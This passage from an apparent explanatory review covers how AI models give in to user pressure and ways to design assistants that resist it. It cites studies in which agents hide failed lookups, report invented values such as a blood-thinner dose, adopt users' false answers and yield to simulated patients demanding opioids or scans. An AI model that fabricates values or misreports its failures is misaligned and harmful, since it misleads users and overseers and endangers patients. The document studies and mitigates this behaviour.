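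Starting a new conversation can also discard valid corrections. Dutta and colleagues also tried a rule that asked the question again in two new conversations whenever the model changed its answer. The rule removed the two false answers that had persisted in 200 cases, but on a separate set of 200 genuine corrections, the number of correct final answers fell from 163 to zero because the new conversations left out the user's evidence along with the pressure. This matters less for a helpline number, which depends on the source and not on the user's arguments. But an assistant that loses a corrected weight for a child will calculate the wrong dose even after looking up the right dose per kilogram. The software has to keep the facts that only the user can supply and repeat the lookup for everything else.

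### When the user wants a short or quick answer

Even a polite request like "just the number, please" leaves a model no room to explain that it found nothing. Parikh told every model to reply briefly, so that study can't show what effect brevity has.

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides indirect evidence. The researchers gave 11 models, now old, tasks that the models couldn't complete because a tool was broken or a file lacked the information. One agent couldn't find the dose of Xarelto, a blood thinner, but gave a specific dose anyway. When the file opened normally but lacked the required information, the agents failed to report the problem 76% of the time on average.

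Many of these tasks required a fixed format, such as choosing one of several options. When Guo and colleagues dropped that requirement for three of the models, the share of unreported failures fell by 22.5 to 40 percentage points. Nobody in these tasks pushed the agent, so the format alone encouraged guessing. A request for "just the number" may well do the same. A designer can keep answers short without this risk by allowing "not found" as an answer, much like the status line that reduced dishonest replies after failed lookups.

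A demand for speed could also lead a company to switch off a model's written reasoning. When Yang and colleagues reran two of their models with maximum reasoning, the rates at which the models adopted false answers to the harder puzzles fell from 19.2% and 12.5% to zero. In Joy and Farhan's tests, reasoning helped one OpenAI model withstand almost two more pushes on average, but a small Microsoft model gave in slightly sooner with it. The benefit should be smaller for phone numbers, because a model can't work them out by reasoning.

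### Pressing for a number, a dose or a citation

None of these studies has a user press an assistant for a value it should look up. The closest test is a set of 25 questions by Yang and colleagues about exact values that nobody can know. Models ended up asserting the user's invented value in 8.0% of those conversations. Qwen3.5-397B and Claude Sonnet 5 never did, while Gemini 3 Flash did in 35.6% of its conversations.

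The result for common facts is a poor guide to how models handle phone numbers. On the harder puzzles, models gave in 3.5% of the time when they could reliably solve the puzzle and 35.5% when they couldn't. Yang and colleagues conclude that most of these models followed the user because they had no answer of their own and the user sounded certain, rather than abandoning what they knew to please the user. A model whose lookup has just failed is in much the same position, because it also has no answer of its own.

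Some questions in medical tests of models ask for something close to an exact value. Ping and colleagues found that models gave in most often on questions about risk factors and how common a disease is, at 16.6%, compared with 1.8–5.5% for other subjects. Even with the verified answer in the system prompt, the rate for these questions was 13.7%. Many of the answers are statistics, which may be harder for a model to defend than an explanation, but the test included only 45 questions on these topics.

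Other medical studies test decisions instead. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), simulated emergency patients pressed 19 models for treatment, and the models gave in to 44.0% of demands for a CT scan, 37.9% for antibiotics and 27.2% for opioids. GPT-5 refused every demand for antibiotics and opioids but agreed to 52% of those for scans. A model that refuses one kind of request may give in to another, so passing a test on opioids wouldn't show that it refuses to guess doses.

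Legal research has many tests for wrong citations, but the ones described here don't include a user who keeps pushing for an answer. *LegalCiteBench* (2026) measures whether models can recall, complete and check citations without a search tool. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) gave models a passage from a court opinion and asked which of several holdings, or legal conclusions, the cited case stood for. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, the right holding was missing, so the correct answer was "none of these". Six ordinary language models still picked a holding in 38–86% of those questions. Accepting the best model's answer only when a second model agreed halved the number of wrong citations.

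The wording of a polite request can also affect how often models invent references. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), ten models invented 74.1% of the references when asked for "recent and influential" work and 55.0% when asked for "seminal and foundational" work. Neither request put pressure on the models, so resisting pressure is only part of the problem.

Two studies of models that interpret images vary how forcefully the user demands an answer. In *Tone Matters* (2026), invented content didn't increase steadily over five levels of insistence, but models stated it much more assertively at the second level than at the first. *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a similar five-level test in which the user demands that the model read text or a time from an image. This is closer to the pharmacy customer's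 request, because the user asks for a value without proposing one.

That difference could change the results in either direction. To agree with the teacher, a model has to contradict its earlier answer that 5 × 9 is 45. After replying that it found no phone number, it can add a "best guess" without taking anything back. But the customer gives it no false number to copy. A proper test would make the lookup fail, have the user ask several more times in different ways, and count every reply that contains a number. It would also include conversations without pushing, to measure how often the model invents numbers anyway.

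### How far each design depends on the model

A design that relies on the model's confidence is vulnerable to user pressure because the model calculates its probabilities from text that includes the user's messages. If a user repeats a wrong number three times, the model may assign it a higher probability, and several samples from the same conversation may all agree on it. Software can reduce this risk by measuring confidence on the original question alone, but this also excludes any genuine correction from the user.

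A trained habit works only if the model keeps to it under pressure, because no external check enforces the rule. The training studies described earlier scored answers to single questions, so they didn't train models to decline a second time. Developers could add persistent users to the training conversations and reward the model only if every reply stays within the rule. The trend towards firmer models is encouraging, but the evidence comes mostly from questions where the model had a correct answer to defend.

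If a list of lookup-only facts is just an instruction to the model, a user can argue with it. In MedPRESS, an instruction not to be sycophantic reduced unsafe replies from 58.0% to 43.9%, which is still far too many for drug doses. If separate software enforces the list, the user's arguments don't affect the rule. The software still has to recognize that "go on, roughly" is a request for the phone number in the previous message, so it must read the conversation and not just the latest line. It also has to check every draft, however often the model repeats it. JevAct would fail here because it lets a proposal through unchecked after two revisions, and a model that a user has persuaded is likely to keep proposing the same thing.

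Suppose 1,000 people press an assistant for phone numbers that its database lacks. If the model gave in as often as models did when pressed for unknowable values, 80 people would receive an invented number, or 356 at Gemini 3 Flash's rate. Software that removes 99% of unsupported numbers would cut the 80 to about one and the 356 to about four. The true rates for phone numbers may be quite different, but the choice of model matters much less with such a filter.

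Having software insert exact values from a database protects the digits most completely. Putting the verified answer in the system prompt didn't stop the models Ping and colleagues tested from giving in, because the models still wrote the reply. When software fills in the value, a parent who insists that the label's dose is too low can't change the number. She may still persuade the model to write beside it that a little more won't hurt, and a filter that looks for digits would miss that sentence.
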